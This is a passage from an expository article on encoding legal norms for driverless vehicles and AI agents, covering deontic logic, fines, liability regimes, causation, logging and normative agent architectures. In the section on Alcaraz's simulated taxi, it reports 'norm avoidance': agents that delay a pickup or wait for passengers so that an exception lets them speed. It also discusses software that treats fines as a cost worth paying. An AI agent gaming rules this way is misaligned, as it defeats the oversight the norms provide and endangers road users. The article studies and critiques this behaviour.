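| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 (worst) | yes | no |

The best situation overall has no collision, so O¬c is true. The better of the two situations without a collision has no stop, so O(¬s | ¬c) is true. The better of the two with a collision has a stop, so O(s | c) is true. All three duties hold at once, even though the vehicle has collided.

The drawback is that O(s | c) and c no longer yield Os. The program can rank what is best after collisions in general but can't conclude what this vehicle ought to do now. If an engineer restores that step and also keeps the step that gave O¬s, the contradiction returns. A common compromise is to reason only from facts that nobody can change anymore. After the impact the collision is settled, so the vehicle ought to stop. The software then has to work out what is settled, and mistakes are dangerous. A car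 that treated a predicted collision as settled half a second too early would begin its after-crash routine when it should still be steering to avoid the collision.

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo proposed a different method in 2006, with an operator, ⊗, that links a duty to the duty that replaces it after a breach. With r for "the vehicle's operator reports the collision without delay", a rule might be

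driving ⇒ O(¬c ⊗ s ⊗ r)

The vehicle ought not to collide. If it does, it ought to stop, and if it fails to stop, the operator ought to report. A program works along this chain of duties and issues only the one it has reached, so the duty to stop does not exist until there has been a collision. The ordinary ban on stopping is a separate defeasible rule, which the duty to stop has to defeat. This approach is closer to how statutes work, and it is easy to run. But a lawyer has to write each chain and each priority by hand. The literature also calls these later duties "compensation", which is misleading because stopping does not compensate an injured person, who can still sue.

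A single chain of duties is also too simple, because the right response depends on the collision. German drivers must stop after an accident, but if the damage is minor they must then move to the side of the road immediately. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped at first and then dragged her 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing. Cruise said in its recall notice that November that the software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is the right response to minor damage, but the car first needed a reliable way to establish that nobody was underneath it.

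Cruise also had duties after the crash. California's DMV took away its permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

### Why a fine does not express a duty

Suppose a driverless delivery van saves 4 euros' worth of time by stopping illegally. The fine is 30 euros, and wardens catch 5 per cent of such stops.

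expected fine = 0.05 × €30 = €1.50

expected gain from the illegal stop = €4.00 − €1.50 = €2.50

Software that minimises cost will make the stop every time. The city could prevent this by raising the fine above 80 euros or catching more than 13.3 per cent of offenders. But on a busy afternoon the same stop might save 6 euros, and then neither change would be enough. The software could also reduce its fines without committing fewer breaches by choosing streets that wardens rarely visit.

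Real fines can be very small relative to the business that incurs them. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that the driverless taxi company Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 and had to pay $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. By September 2025 Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California, so the fines come to roughly 5 cents a trip. These figures suggest that the fines alone give the company little financial reason to change anything. They do not prove that Waymo's software accepts fines for the sake of convenience, because the cars may misread kerb signs or find nowhere lawful to let a passenger out.

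The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described this way of looking at law in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He advised anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" does, who wants only to predict what the courts will do to him. To such a person, a legal duty is just a prediction that something unpleasant will follow certain conduct. Holmes was advising lawyers and wanted to keep law apart from morals, and his advice is sound for a lawyer with a hard-nosed client. The delivery van fits his description of the bad man, though it has no malice.

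Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* that this view misses the difference between a fine and a tax. Conduct can lead to either, but a person who is fined has done something they had a duty not to do. Hart thought legal theory should give at least as much attention to the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if somebody tells him what that is. The EU's approval rules treat manufacturers as puzzled men. They require the vehicle to comply with traffic rules and do not let manufacturers pay instead of complying.

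The difference affects how engineers write objectives. A common method is to give the planner a score for each plan and subtract a penalty w for every breach:

score = benefit of the plan − w × number of breaches

A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite w the engineer chooses. If w equals the expected fine, it represents only the fine and leaves out the duty. If w is very large, the van will not stop illegally even to avoid blocking an ambulance, unless the definition of a breach includes that exception. A penalty term also cannot represent a breach that costs nothing, because w would be zero and the breach would not affect the calculation. It is safer to record whether a norm was kept separately from what the breach cost.

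### California's notices of noncompliance

An AI system can break the law without being penalized. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo made an illegal U-turn at a traffic light in San Bruno, California, in front of police officers, the Miami Herald reports. An officer stopped the car and found no driver to cite, so the department told Waymo about the error instead, according to Speedway Media. State law at the time required officers to give a traffic citation to a licensed person. Parking tickets can go to the vehicle's registered owner, which explains how a company could receive thousands of them but no ticket for a U-turn.

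Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. Section 38752 of the state's Vehicle Code provides for the notice, and the DMV set out the procedure in rules adopted on 28 April. The notice lists the alleged violation, date, time, place and number plate, and confirms that the autonomous technology was engaged.

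If the San Bruno stop happened today, the officer would leave the notice in the car with the registration papers or hand it to a company representative at the scene. Waymo would then have 72 hours after receiving the notice to submit it to the California DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review. To mark it that way, the officer must reasonably believe that the car's driving posed a danger or risk of injury to others. The DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that misses either deadline, according to its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

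After a traffic stop, the company under suspicion delivers the notice to the regulator itself. The California State Assembly paper points out that it is unclear how police could check that a notice arrived. When officers issue a notice without stopping the car, they must send it to both the DMV and the manufacturer within 72 hours. It is also uncertain when the company's deadline starts. The statute counts from the moment of issue unless the DMV decides otherwise, and the DMV chose to count from receipt without defining "receipt" in the section on notices. If an officer leaves a notice in a car at 11 p.m. on Friday and staff first open the compartment on Monday morning, either time could count as receipt, and the two are more than two days apart.

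The section on notices in the adopted text, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, sets no fine and no equivalent of penalty points. The Assembly paper also finds "no specified penalties", and contrasts this with a human driver's ticket, which costs money and can eventually lead to the loss of the driver's licence. Press accounts disagree about whether a notice carries a fine. newmobility.news' *No driver, no excuse* (2026) reports that manufacturers "can be fined directly", CBS News calls the notices tickets, and a California DMV press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says police can "cite" companies.

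After a notice, the DMV said, it will investigate and decide what remediation, if any, is required, and it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix the problem (The Washington Times, 2026). It can demand camera footage and records of the car's speed, braking and steering commands. The new rules also let it reduce the size of a fleet, limit where or when the fleet operates, or require a person on board. Under the earlier rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had taken action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai.

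No set number of notices triggers any of these measures. The statute provides that a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but a documented record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. Holmes's bad man would likewise worry little about one notice and much more about a long record of them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the kind of measure he would fear. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and the ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the fault.

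### Who answers in Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, a company of good repute and sound finances that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Some vehicles will also have a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is able to take over. While the car drives itself, this person is immune from offences arising from how it drives, such as running a red light. The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance or the condition of the tyres. If the car signals the user to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out.

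The regulator treats the authorised entity as a regulated business, not just as a substitute driver who is liable for the driver's fines. It can order the entity to correct a fault, order redress for people affected, impose a financial penalty, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding safety information from it, can be a crime. The regime is not yet fully in operation, so these powers are untested in practice.

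Compensation in Britain is handled separately, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first, without that person having to find the software error. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper must compensate people whom the vehicle injures in operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong, except in narrow cases such as force majeure. The keeper is roughly the person or company that uses the vehicle for its own purposes and pays its running costs. A human driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. If the vehicle has no driver, the keeper is the obvious defendant. German law doubles the maximum compensation for death and injury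 under these provisions, from 5 to 10 million euros, if an automated driving function caused the harm. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must also buy insurance that covers the technical supervisor.

| | After an illegal manoeuvre by a driverless car | After an injury |
|---|---|---|
| California | Police notify the manufacturer; no fine, but the DMV may act on the permit | The injured person claims against the company, which must prove in advance that it can pay |
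| Britain | The regulator may sanction the authorised entity; a user-in-charge is immune | The insurer pays, then recovers from whoever was responsible |
| Germany | The keeper and technical supervisor answer for breaches of their own duties | The keeper is liable without fault, and insurance pays |

### Fault, strict liability and defective products

Under fault-based liability, injured people must usually prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand reduced the first part to an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss L:

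B < P × L

Suppose a 40-euro heater would keep ice off a car's camera, and without it one car in 10,000 will at some time injure somebody, at a cost of 600,000 euros. The expected loss is 60 euros per car, which is more than the price of the heater, so leaving it out is careless. If the heater cost 80 euros, leaving it out would not be careless on this test, and the injured person would have no claim in negligence. Courts rarely do this calculation so literally. They sometimes also have to consider what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish when a program made the choice.

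Under strict liability, it doesn't matter whether the keeper took care, so the German keeper pays in both versions of the example. The injured person doesn't have to argue about engineering, and the keeper pays even for accidents that no sensible precaution would have prevented. Critics object that this can make careful people pay. Strict liability also weakens the link between liability and norms, because the keeper can't avoid liability by using a log to prove that the car obeyed every traffic rule.

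Product liability is in between, because the manufacturer is liable without fault but only if its product was defective. In the EU, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive on product liability. Member states must apply the new rules to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continue to cover earlier products. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, so the developer of an AI system can be liable as its manufacturer. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

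The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. That would be hopeless for a pedestrian with no access to the car's data, so the directive changes the rules on evidence. Once claimants have made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, and to present it in a way that people can understand. The court must then presume a defect in any of these cases:

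- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product did not comply with a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The court must also presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant may rebut all these presumptions.

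The presumption about mandatory safety requirements could be important for driverless vehicles. EU approval rules require them to obey national traffic law, which exists largely to prevent collisions. If a driverless car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist could therefore argue that the court must presume a defect. The manufacturer would presumably reply that one lapse does not mean the product as a whole failed to comply. No court has yet decided the point. The cyclist's argument would be harder to make in Britain, even if the directive applied there, because a vehicle can be authorised there with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions.

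In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue on the basis of fault. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a defendant's breach of a duty of care caused an AI system's output. The Commission said in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's law still governs fault-based claims.

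The product liability directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. If recruitment software ranks a job applicant lower because of her maternity leave, she cannot claim under the directive and has to rely on equality law, which has its own rules for shifting the burden of proof.

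### One collision with two faults

All of these systems need an account of what caused what, if only so that whoever paid first can recover the money from someone else. Suppose a driverless van is travelling at the 50 km/h speed limit when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, and the van hits him. Investigators find two faults. A software update had slowed pedestrian detection, so the van started braking after 1.2 seconds instead of 0.5. The keeper had also skipped a service, and the worn brakes slowed the van at only 4 m/s² instead of 8.

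With v for speed, δ for the delay and a for the deceleration, the van needs vδ + v²/(2a) metres to stop:

| Faults present | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 19.0 m | the van stops 6 m short |
| slow detection only | 28.7 m | impact at 28 km/h |
| worn brakes only | 31.1 m | impact at 25 km/h |
| both | 40.8 m | impact at 40 km/h |

Lawyers usually begin with the "but for" test, asking whether the collision would have happened without a particular fault. Here, either the slow detection or the worn brakes alone would have led to a collision. The test therefore clears both the manufacturer and the keeper, although the van would have stopped in time if neither had made a mistake.

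Formal theories of causation deal with this well. In the approach that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005, an analyst writes down how each variable depends on the others. Here C (collision) is true if D (slow detection) or B (worn brakes) is true:

C = D ∨ B

The analyst then asks whether changing D would change C in some suitable variation of the actual case. It would if the brakes were sound, so the slow detection counts as a cause. The faulty brakes count as a cause by the same reasoning. Halpern's later revision treats the two faults together as the cause and each as a part of it. To divide responsibility, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed giving each factor a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that factor would change the outcome. Each fault needs one other change, so each scores one half.

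The model also excludes irrelevant breaches. If the van had failed to signal when it left the depot, it would have breached traffic law, but no chain of dependence would connect that breach to the collision.

Whether a fault passes the but-for test can depend on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is "a collision", neither fault passes. If it is "a collision at more than 30 km/h", both pass, because removing either one brings the impact below that speed. There is a good case for the second description, because a pedestrian is much more likely to survive the slower impact. But the equations do not determine which description to use, so whoever chooses the outcome variable decides part of the dispute.

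A court also has to judge whether a delay of 1.2 seconds makes a van less safe than people are entitled to expect, and whether skipping one service was careless. The pedestrian's step into the road is also a cause under both the but-for test and Halpern and Pearl's, and the court must decide whether he was at fault. The score of one half comes from counting changes, and it would be the same if the keeper had ignored three warnings about the brakes. Under the EU directive, the keeper's neglect could not reduce what the manufacturer owes the pedestrian, although the pedestrian's own fault could. The split between manufacturer and keeper would matter when they or their insurers settled with each other.

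### Records that let people assign responsibility

This analysis does not require the van to reason about liability while it drives. Instructing it to minimise the company's expected damages would turn it back into Holmes's bad man, who cares about the law only for its consequences to him. The lawyers and engineers mostly need a record detailed enough to rebuild a table like the one above.

| What to record | What it might show about the van |
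|---|---|
| The version of the rules and the map in use | The limit was 50 km/h that day, and the van had the current figure |
| What the system perceived, and when | The pedestrian was in plain view for 0.7 seconds before the software classified him |
| The alternatives it considered | It rejected a swerve to the left because a cyclist was coming |
| Orders it received | No officer's signal or geofencing order applied on that street |
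| Human interventions | A remote assistant had confirmed the route 40 seconds earlier |

The software version and the condition of the brakes also belong in the record, since both faults in the example came from them. If the record omits the version of the rules, an investigator could judge the drive by limits that came into force later. A late geofencing extension can cause the same mistake.

The alternatives are the hardest entry to get right, because a trained network that goes straight from camera images to steering commands may never generate any. A planner that generates ten manoeuvres and scores them can save the list.

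Existing rules require only part of such a record. California, for example, requires a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer must preserve the data for three years. The remote assistant's confirmation, 40 seconds before the impact, could fall outside that window. The duty would not have applied to the San Bruno U-turn, because there was no collision.

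Companies also have mixed reasons for keeping more records than the law requires. A full log can clear a manufacturer whose system braked correctly when the van's brakes were worn out, but it can also prove that an update slowed detection. The EU directive penalises a defendant that withholds evidence, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has, so a manufacturer that never recorded what its system detected would have no such record to hand over. If that made the case excessively difficult for an injured pedestrian to prove, the court might relax the standard of proof, but he would still have to persuade it that a defect was likely.

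## Building agents that act on encoded norms

Researchers were writing norms into software long before legislators turned to driverless cars. They studied open systems such as electronic markets, where programs with different owners interact and may not cooperate. As Ghoroghi recounts, work on normative multi-agent systems turned obligations and prohibitions into data that a program could read and apply while it ran. Electronic institutions combined a machine-readable list of roles and norms with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. An electronic auction house, for example, might admit only registered bidders, reject bids below the reserve price and suspend a buyer who does not pay.

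In such an auction house the institution applies the norms, so the bidding programs don't need to encode them. A car on a public road has no such institution to apply them, so its maker must decide where to put the norms in the car's software. They can go into a filter that blocks forbidden actions, a monitor that detects breaches, a planner that searches for a lawful course of action, or an agent that deliberates about norms alongside its goals.

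### A van on the tram tracks

Suppose a driverless van has followed a lorry onto tram tracks, and the lorry breaks down. Local law forbids stopping on the tracks for any reason, crossing the solid line on the left, and reversing in this one-way street. The van can wait, cross the line or reverse, and each option breaks a norm.

A filter sits between the software that chooses actions and the brakes and steering, and lets through only actions that break none of the norms. In the tracks example, it rejects all three actions, so the designer needs a default for when every action is rejected. Stopping is the obvious default, but it is one of the three rejected actions. Trading firms rarely have this problem because they can block an order and do nothing else, which is a large part of why hard blocks suit trading.

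Alcaraz describes a filter that Neufeld and colleagues built for an agent that learns by trial and error. A supervisor works out which actions are legal, and the agent chooses among those. If none is legal, the agent has to take an illegal one, and because it has learned to predict only rewards, it has no basis for picking the least harmful. An action can also be legal now but make a later breach unavoidable. Driving onto the tracks behind the lorry was legal at the time, so a filter that tests one action at a time would have allowed it. The physical counterpart in robotics is the "inevitable collision state", from which a vehicle will hit something whatever it does next. The survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes planners that avoid such states.

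A monitor still works when the van faces this dilemma, because it doesn't choose actions, but it can't resolve the dilemma. It reports a breach whatever the van does, and a person has to judge whether that breach was the least bad one available.

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that keeps to the norms from start to finish. A good planner would have predicted that the lorry might leave no room beyond the tracks, and would have held the van back. Once the van is on the tracks, the result depends on how the engineer has stated the norms. If they are absolute constraints, the search finds no solution. Alcaraz points out that a method by Makarova and Abbas, which completes a task while avoiding forbidden states, does not cover such conflicts. If the engineer has ranked the norms, as in a rulebook, the planner can choose the least serious breach, which here is probably crossing the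 line when nothing is coming.

Mehdipour and colleagues give an example of ranked rules for autonomous vehicles, in which keeping clear of pedestrians takes priority over staying in lane, and staying in lane takes priority over obeying the speed limit. But they found no consensus on how far these vehicles should follow complex, ranked rules. Most of the papers they reviewed specify only that some unwanted event, such as a collision, never happens.

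A deliberating agent can reconsider its goals as well as its route. Many designs follow the belief-desire-intention model, in which the agent stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. The van's planner treats the delivery address as fixed, whereas a deliberating agent could abandon the delivery because it cannot be made lawfully. That might have kept the van off the tracks, but it does not help now, since the van still has to wait, cross or reverse. Alcaraz describes an architecture by Kollingbaum and Norman in which the agent labels forbidden actions but keeps them as options, and breaks a norm only when it cannot comply with all of them. Another, by Dignum and colleagues, considers the severity of the punishment when it selects a plan, which risks letting the agent break a norm whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty.

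In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) propose a deliberating agent that writes software with the help of a language model. The agent would check its goals and plans against norms and monitor its actions for breaches. For example, it would reject or revise a goal that involves storing users' data unlawfully, discard a plan that writes secret access keys into the code, and detect and delete users' internet addresses if a badly configured logging tool recorded them. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the agent but leave the reasoning about norms to future work.

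The designs suit different legal demands.

| Design | Legal demand it suits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A fixed limit on each action | EU price and value limits on orders; the top speed of a C1 drone |
| Monitor | Detecting, counting or reporting breaches | Surveillance for market manipulation; Britain's "acceptably low" risk of infractions |
| Planner | Lawful conduct over a whole journey | The EU's point 1.3; Germany's duty to stop when every way forward is unlawful |
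| Deliberating agent | Duties that change with orders and earlier breaches | Leaving a geofenced area; duties after a collision |

None of these laws prescribes a particular design. A careful manufacturer would probably combine several designs, using a planner to find a lawful route, a filter to catch the planner's mistakes and a monitor to keep the record. The case for the deliberating agent is the weakest, because a planner with up-to-date rules could also handle a geofencing order.

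### A taxi that learns what counts as a violation

In π-NoCCHIO, the system that Alcaraz built, the learner stands for Pinocchio and its supervisor, the judge, for Jiminy Cricket. After each action by a simulated taxi:

1. The judge turns the new situation into facts, such as "on the road" or "parking space within 40 metres".
2. For each norm, software models of the interested parties, here the taxi company and the police, supply arguments about whether it applies. The company's model argues that taxis may stop on the road to pick up passengers. The police model replies that this exception lapses if there is a parking space nearby.
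3. If the norm still applies and the taxi has broken it, the judge sends the learner a violation signal of −1.
4. The learner updates two separate estimates for the action it took, one of future reward and one of future violations.

The trained taxi first finds the actions with the fewest expected norm violations, then takes the one among them with the highest reward. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting by the road, the speed limit is 50 km/h, and there is a parking space nearby.

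| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h to the parking space. If the designer had subtracted a penalty of 30 points per violation from the reward, the taxi would have stopped on the road. Because the agent estimates reward and violations separately, no reward can outweigh a violation. If every action violates a norm, the taxi takes the one with the fewest expected violations. In the basic version all norms count equally, so driving slightly too fast is as bad as driving on the pavement, but a designer can add weights or a ranking.

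A variant tolerates a small margin of expected violations. With a margin of 0.3, the taxi may choose an action with 0.2 expected violations if it brings more reward. A margin of zero resembles the EU standard for driverless cars, which requires strict compliance, and a small positive margin resembles the British standard, which allows an acceptable risk. The comparison is imperfect because the margin also permits deliberate breaches, as when the taxi took a short cut over the pavement in one test with a margin of 1.

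Alcaraz tested the system on a 10-by-10 grid with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi scored 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. In another version, an operator's command sometimes switched off the exceptions to the speed limit, and the taxi learned to obey the command. Alcaraz compared only two variants of his own agent, so the results do not show whether a simple filter would have done as well. He wrote the norms by hand, and he mentions no review by lawyers in his account of the experiment.

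In a version where waiting carried no penalty until a passenger was on board, the taxi delayed picking up its passenger until evening. The rules treated a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late, and a late taxi was allowed to speed. Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent brings about an exception so that it no longer has to comply. A program checking the trace would find no breach, though a court might not accept an excuse that a taxi company had created for itself. Any system that maximises a score under rules with exceptions could do the same, including an ordinary planner.

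To study this, Alcaraz built six small decision problems. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it can earn more reward by waiting for extra passengers and then speeding. An agent that only maximised reward behaved properly in one of the six problems. Three increasingly elaborate methods succeeded in four, five and all six, respectively. The best method also records whether the agent was responsible for the exception and whether it had a legitimate reason, such as serving a busy stop. Alcaraz decided what counted as proper behaviour, and he accepts that readers may disagree about one case.

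He also tested his algorithm, which learns exceptions from recorded decisions, on six standard datasets covering subjects such as medical diagnoses, congressional votes and types of wine. Its average accuracy was 91.5%, against about 89.5% for a common classifier, and one set of heart-disease records accounts for the whole lead. The results show that the algorithm can classify, but not that it can recover the exceptions to a statute.

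### Checking a care robot's rules for conflicts

With only three norms, a person can find the contradictions by reading them. Larger rule sets need a systematic check, especially if several people wrote them. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) set out a process for this in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. They call the norms SLEEC norms, after the initials, and write them in a small language that people without technical training can read. A rule has a trigger, a response and often a deadline:

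when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes

The process for building an agent that follows encoded norms has five stages: listing what the agent can do, writing the rules with stakeholders such as lawyers and users, checking the rules against one another, building them into the agent, and verifying the result. In the written rules, exceptions begin with "unless". If a stage cannot succeed, the developers should cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good outcome.

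Their example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. If the person falls, the robot must call for help within four minutes. But if the person does not agree to the call, the robot must not make it for four minutes. Suppose the person falls at 10:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 10:01. The robot has to call by 10:03 because of the smoke, but may not call before 10:04 because of the refusal. A program called a model checker, which explores the possible sequences of events, finds this conflict automatically. (The ban lasts four minutes in the paper's table of rules and three in its text, a small reminder of how easily such figures slip. The rules can conflict with either.)

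Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict but also weakens the person's refusal after every fall, even when there is no fire. An exception for the smoke alarm would have left the refusal intact the rest of the time. The checker can show that a repair removes a conflict, but choosing between repairs requires legal and ethical judgement.

The model checker also tests for redundancy, where obeying one rule always means obeying another. A rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant next to the two-minute rule. It would do no harm at first, but if somebody later relaxed the two-minute limit to eight minutes, the forgotten rule would still require a call within five.

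A different tool, which examines the whole rule set at once, found a more serious fault. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the rules prevented the robot from calling for help when the person needed it most. The repair limits the ban to people who are responsive. This one-word change means the robot must also be able to detect whether a person is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

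The last stage compares the rules with a model of the robot's design. In the example, engineers had designed the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The verification tool produced a sequence of events in which the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help after five minutes instead of four.

Lawyers help write the rules in this process, but Calinescu and colleagues report no measurements of how well the resulting rules match the law. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a related tool that uses a language model to explain the model checker's output and suggest repairs. In a user study, two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair each set of rules with planted faults. Both groups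 fixed all four faults with the language model and two without it.

Both groups used the language model on their first task and worked without it on their second. Tiredness on the second task may have exaggerated the model's benefit, although practice would have had the opposite effect. The lawyers were the test subjects, and nobody graded their repairs for legal correctness. A repair counted as a success if the checker found no further faults.

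### A verifier for data transfers

In *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025) tested a system that checks whether a planned use of personal data complies with Article 16 of Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information. Article 16 forbids a business to use personal data beyond its stated purpose without the person's prior consent, with some exceptions. They tested the system against cases with right and wrong answers.

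The system splits a plan into separate actions. For each action, one agent interprets the law, another examines the business context, and a third assesses the privacy risks. A coordinator combines their answers into a verdict. All four agents and the single-agent baseline use the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. Nguyen and colleagues created 200 cases, 50 of each type.

| Type of case | Single agent correct | Four agents correct |
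|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 16% | 90% |
| Clearly unlawful | 100% | 100% |
| Lawful because of consent | 48% | 58% |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 40% |
| All | 51% | 72% |

The single agent caught every clear breach largely because it rejected nearly everything, including 84% of the clearly lawful uses. Most of the four agents' improvement over it came from removing these false alarms. On ambiguous cases, both systems did worse than a coin toss. A company could perhaps use the four agents to sort out routine requests, but it would still need a lawyer for the difficult ones.

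The agents work from the article in ordinary language, so the verifier has no formal encoding for a lawyer to check. Lawyers could have checked the answers that counted as correct, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report that any did. The single agent took 1.4 seconds per case and the four agents took 9.3, which is acceptable for a data transfer but too slow for steering a car. The model was old by 2025, so a current one might well score higher.

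### One rule with its source and dates

To apply an encoded rule, a program needs the rule's jurisdiction and the date it took effect. LegalRuleML, a format that the standards body OASIS approved in 2021, stores this information with the rule. It is written in XML, a general system for labelling structured text, and it resolves conflicts by ranking rules, as Nguyen and colleagues mention. The table shows a simplified version of the Japanese rule from their test, in the notation for defeasible rules, with two of the rule's four exceptions.

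| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Act on the Protection of Personal Information, Article 16 |
| Jurisdiction | Japan |
| In force | 30 May 2017 to 31 March 2022 |
| Addressee | A business that handles personal information |
| r1 | The use exceeds the stated purpose, and the person has not consented ⇝ F use |
| e1 | The use is based on a law or regulation ⇝ P use |
| e2 | The use is necessary to protect life, body or property, and consent is difficult to obtain ⇝ P use |
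| Priority | e1 > r1, e2 > r1 |

LegalRuleML can also record who made an interpretation and store competing interpretations together. This is useful for a phrase like "difficult to obtain", which a company and a regulator may read differently. The format does not make the phrase more exact, so a program still needs a way to decide whether the phrase applies.

The end date is there because Japan amended the Act. On 1 April 2022 the provision moved to Article 18 and gained two exceptions for academic research. (The 2025 test used the earlier article number and the earlier four exceptions.) Someone maintaining an encoded version would have had to do at least the following:

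1. Give the old rule an end date but keep it, because a dispute about a transfer in March 2022 still depends on it.
2. Correct every reference to Article 16, a number that now belongs to an article of definitions.
3. Encode the new exceptions and their priorities, and have a lawyer compare them with the text.
4. Find out whether the company's records contain the facts that the exceptions depend on, such as whether the recipient is a research institution.
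5. Check the whole rule set again for conflicts and redundancy, because a new permission may contradict a prohibition in another statute.
6. Test the agent again, and update any evidence of compliance that refers to the old rules.

An amendment can also change a rule's effect without changing its text. If parliament widened the definition of "personal information", for example, r1 would cover more data. The person maintaining the rules therefore needs a list of the definitions each rule depends on.

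### Normative agents compared with external checkers

Keeping norms separate from the planner makes them easy to update, but it does not require the agent to reason with them. Calinescu and colleagues propose rules that run alongside the robot as guardrails, essentially filters and monitors, which developers can change without fully retraining it. Alcaraz's taxi is closer to an agent that has learned its norms in training, which makes it harder to update. An operator can switch a known norm on or off but cannot add a new one after training, because the taxi has never learned how to act on it.

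This approach is also no better than an external checker at explaining what the taxi did. Alcaraz suggests removing the models of the taxi company and the police from the finished taxi, to keep their reasoning private, and reconnecting them after an accident. Investigators could then find out which norms applied and why. But the models' arguments would explain the judge's verdict, not the taxi's choice, which came from its learned estimates.

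The case for normative agents is strongest where norms conflict. When every action breaks a norm, the taxi can still choose, and because its estimates cover more than the next action, it can accept one breach now to avoid two later. The evidence for this is limited to small problems with known outcomes. An external checker that ranked complete plans could also provide some of the same benefit.

The agent and the checker share two weaknesses. Neither can apply a norm that nobody has written down, and Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's view that no set of rules could cover every conceivable circumstance. Both also depend on perception. The simulated taxi received its exact position and a correct list of the objects on the map, but a real taxi would have to recognise a pavement under snow. Alcaraz describes extracting such facts from raw observations as a long-standing problem in AI.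 A separate checker is therefore most useful when it has its own sensors, or at least its own map.

The resources each design needs are harder to compare. Alcaraz measured only 6 milliseconds to work out which arguments prevail in a set of 2,000. Training was also quick on a grid of 100 squares, but he has yet to adapt the method to the larger neural networks that a real vehicle would need. Most of the work in either design is probably the legal work of writing the norms and keeping them current, which none of these projects measured.

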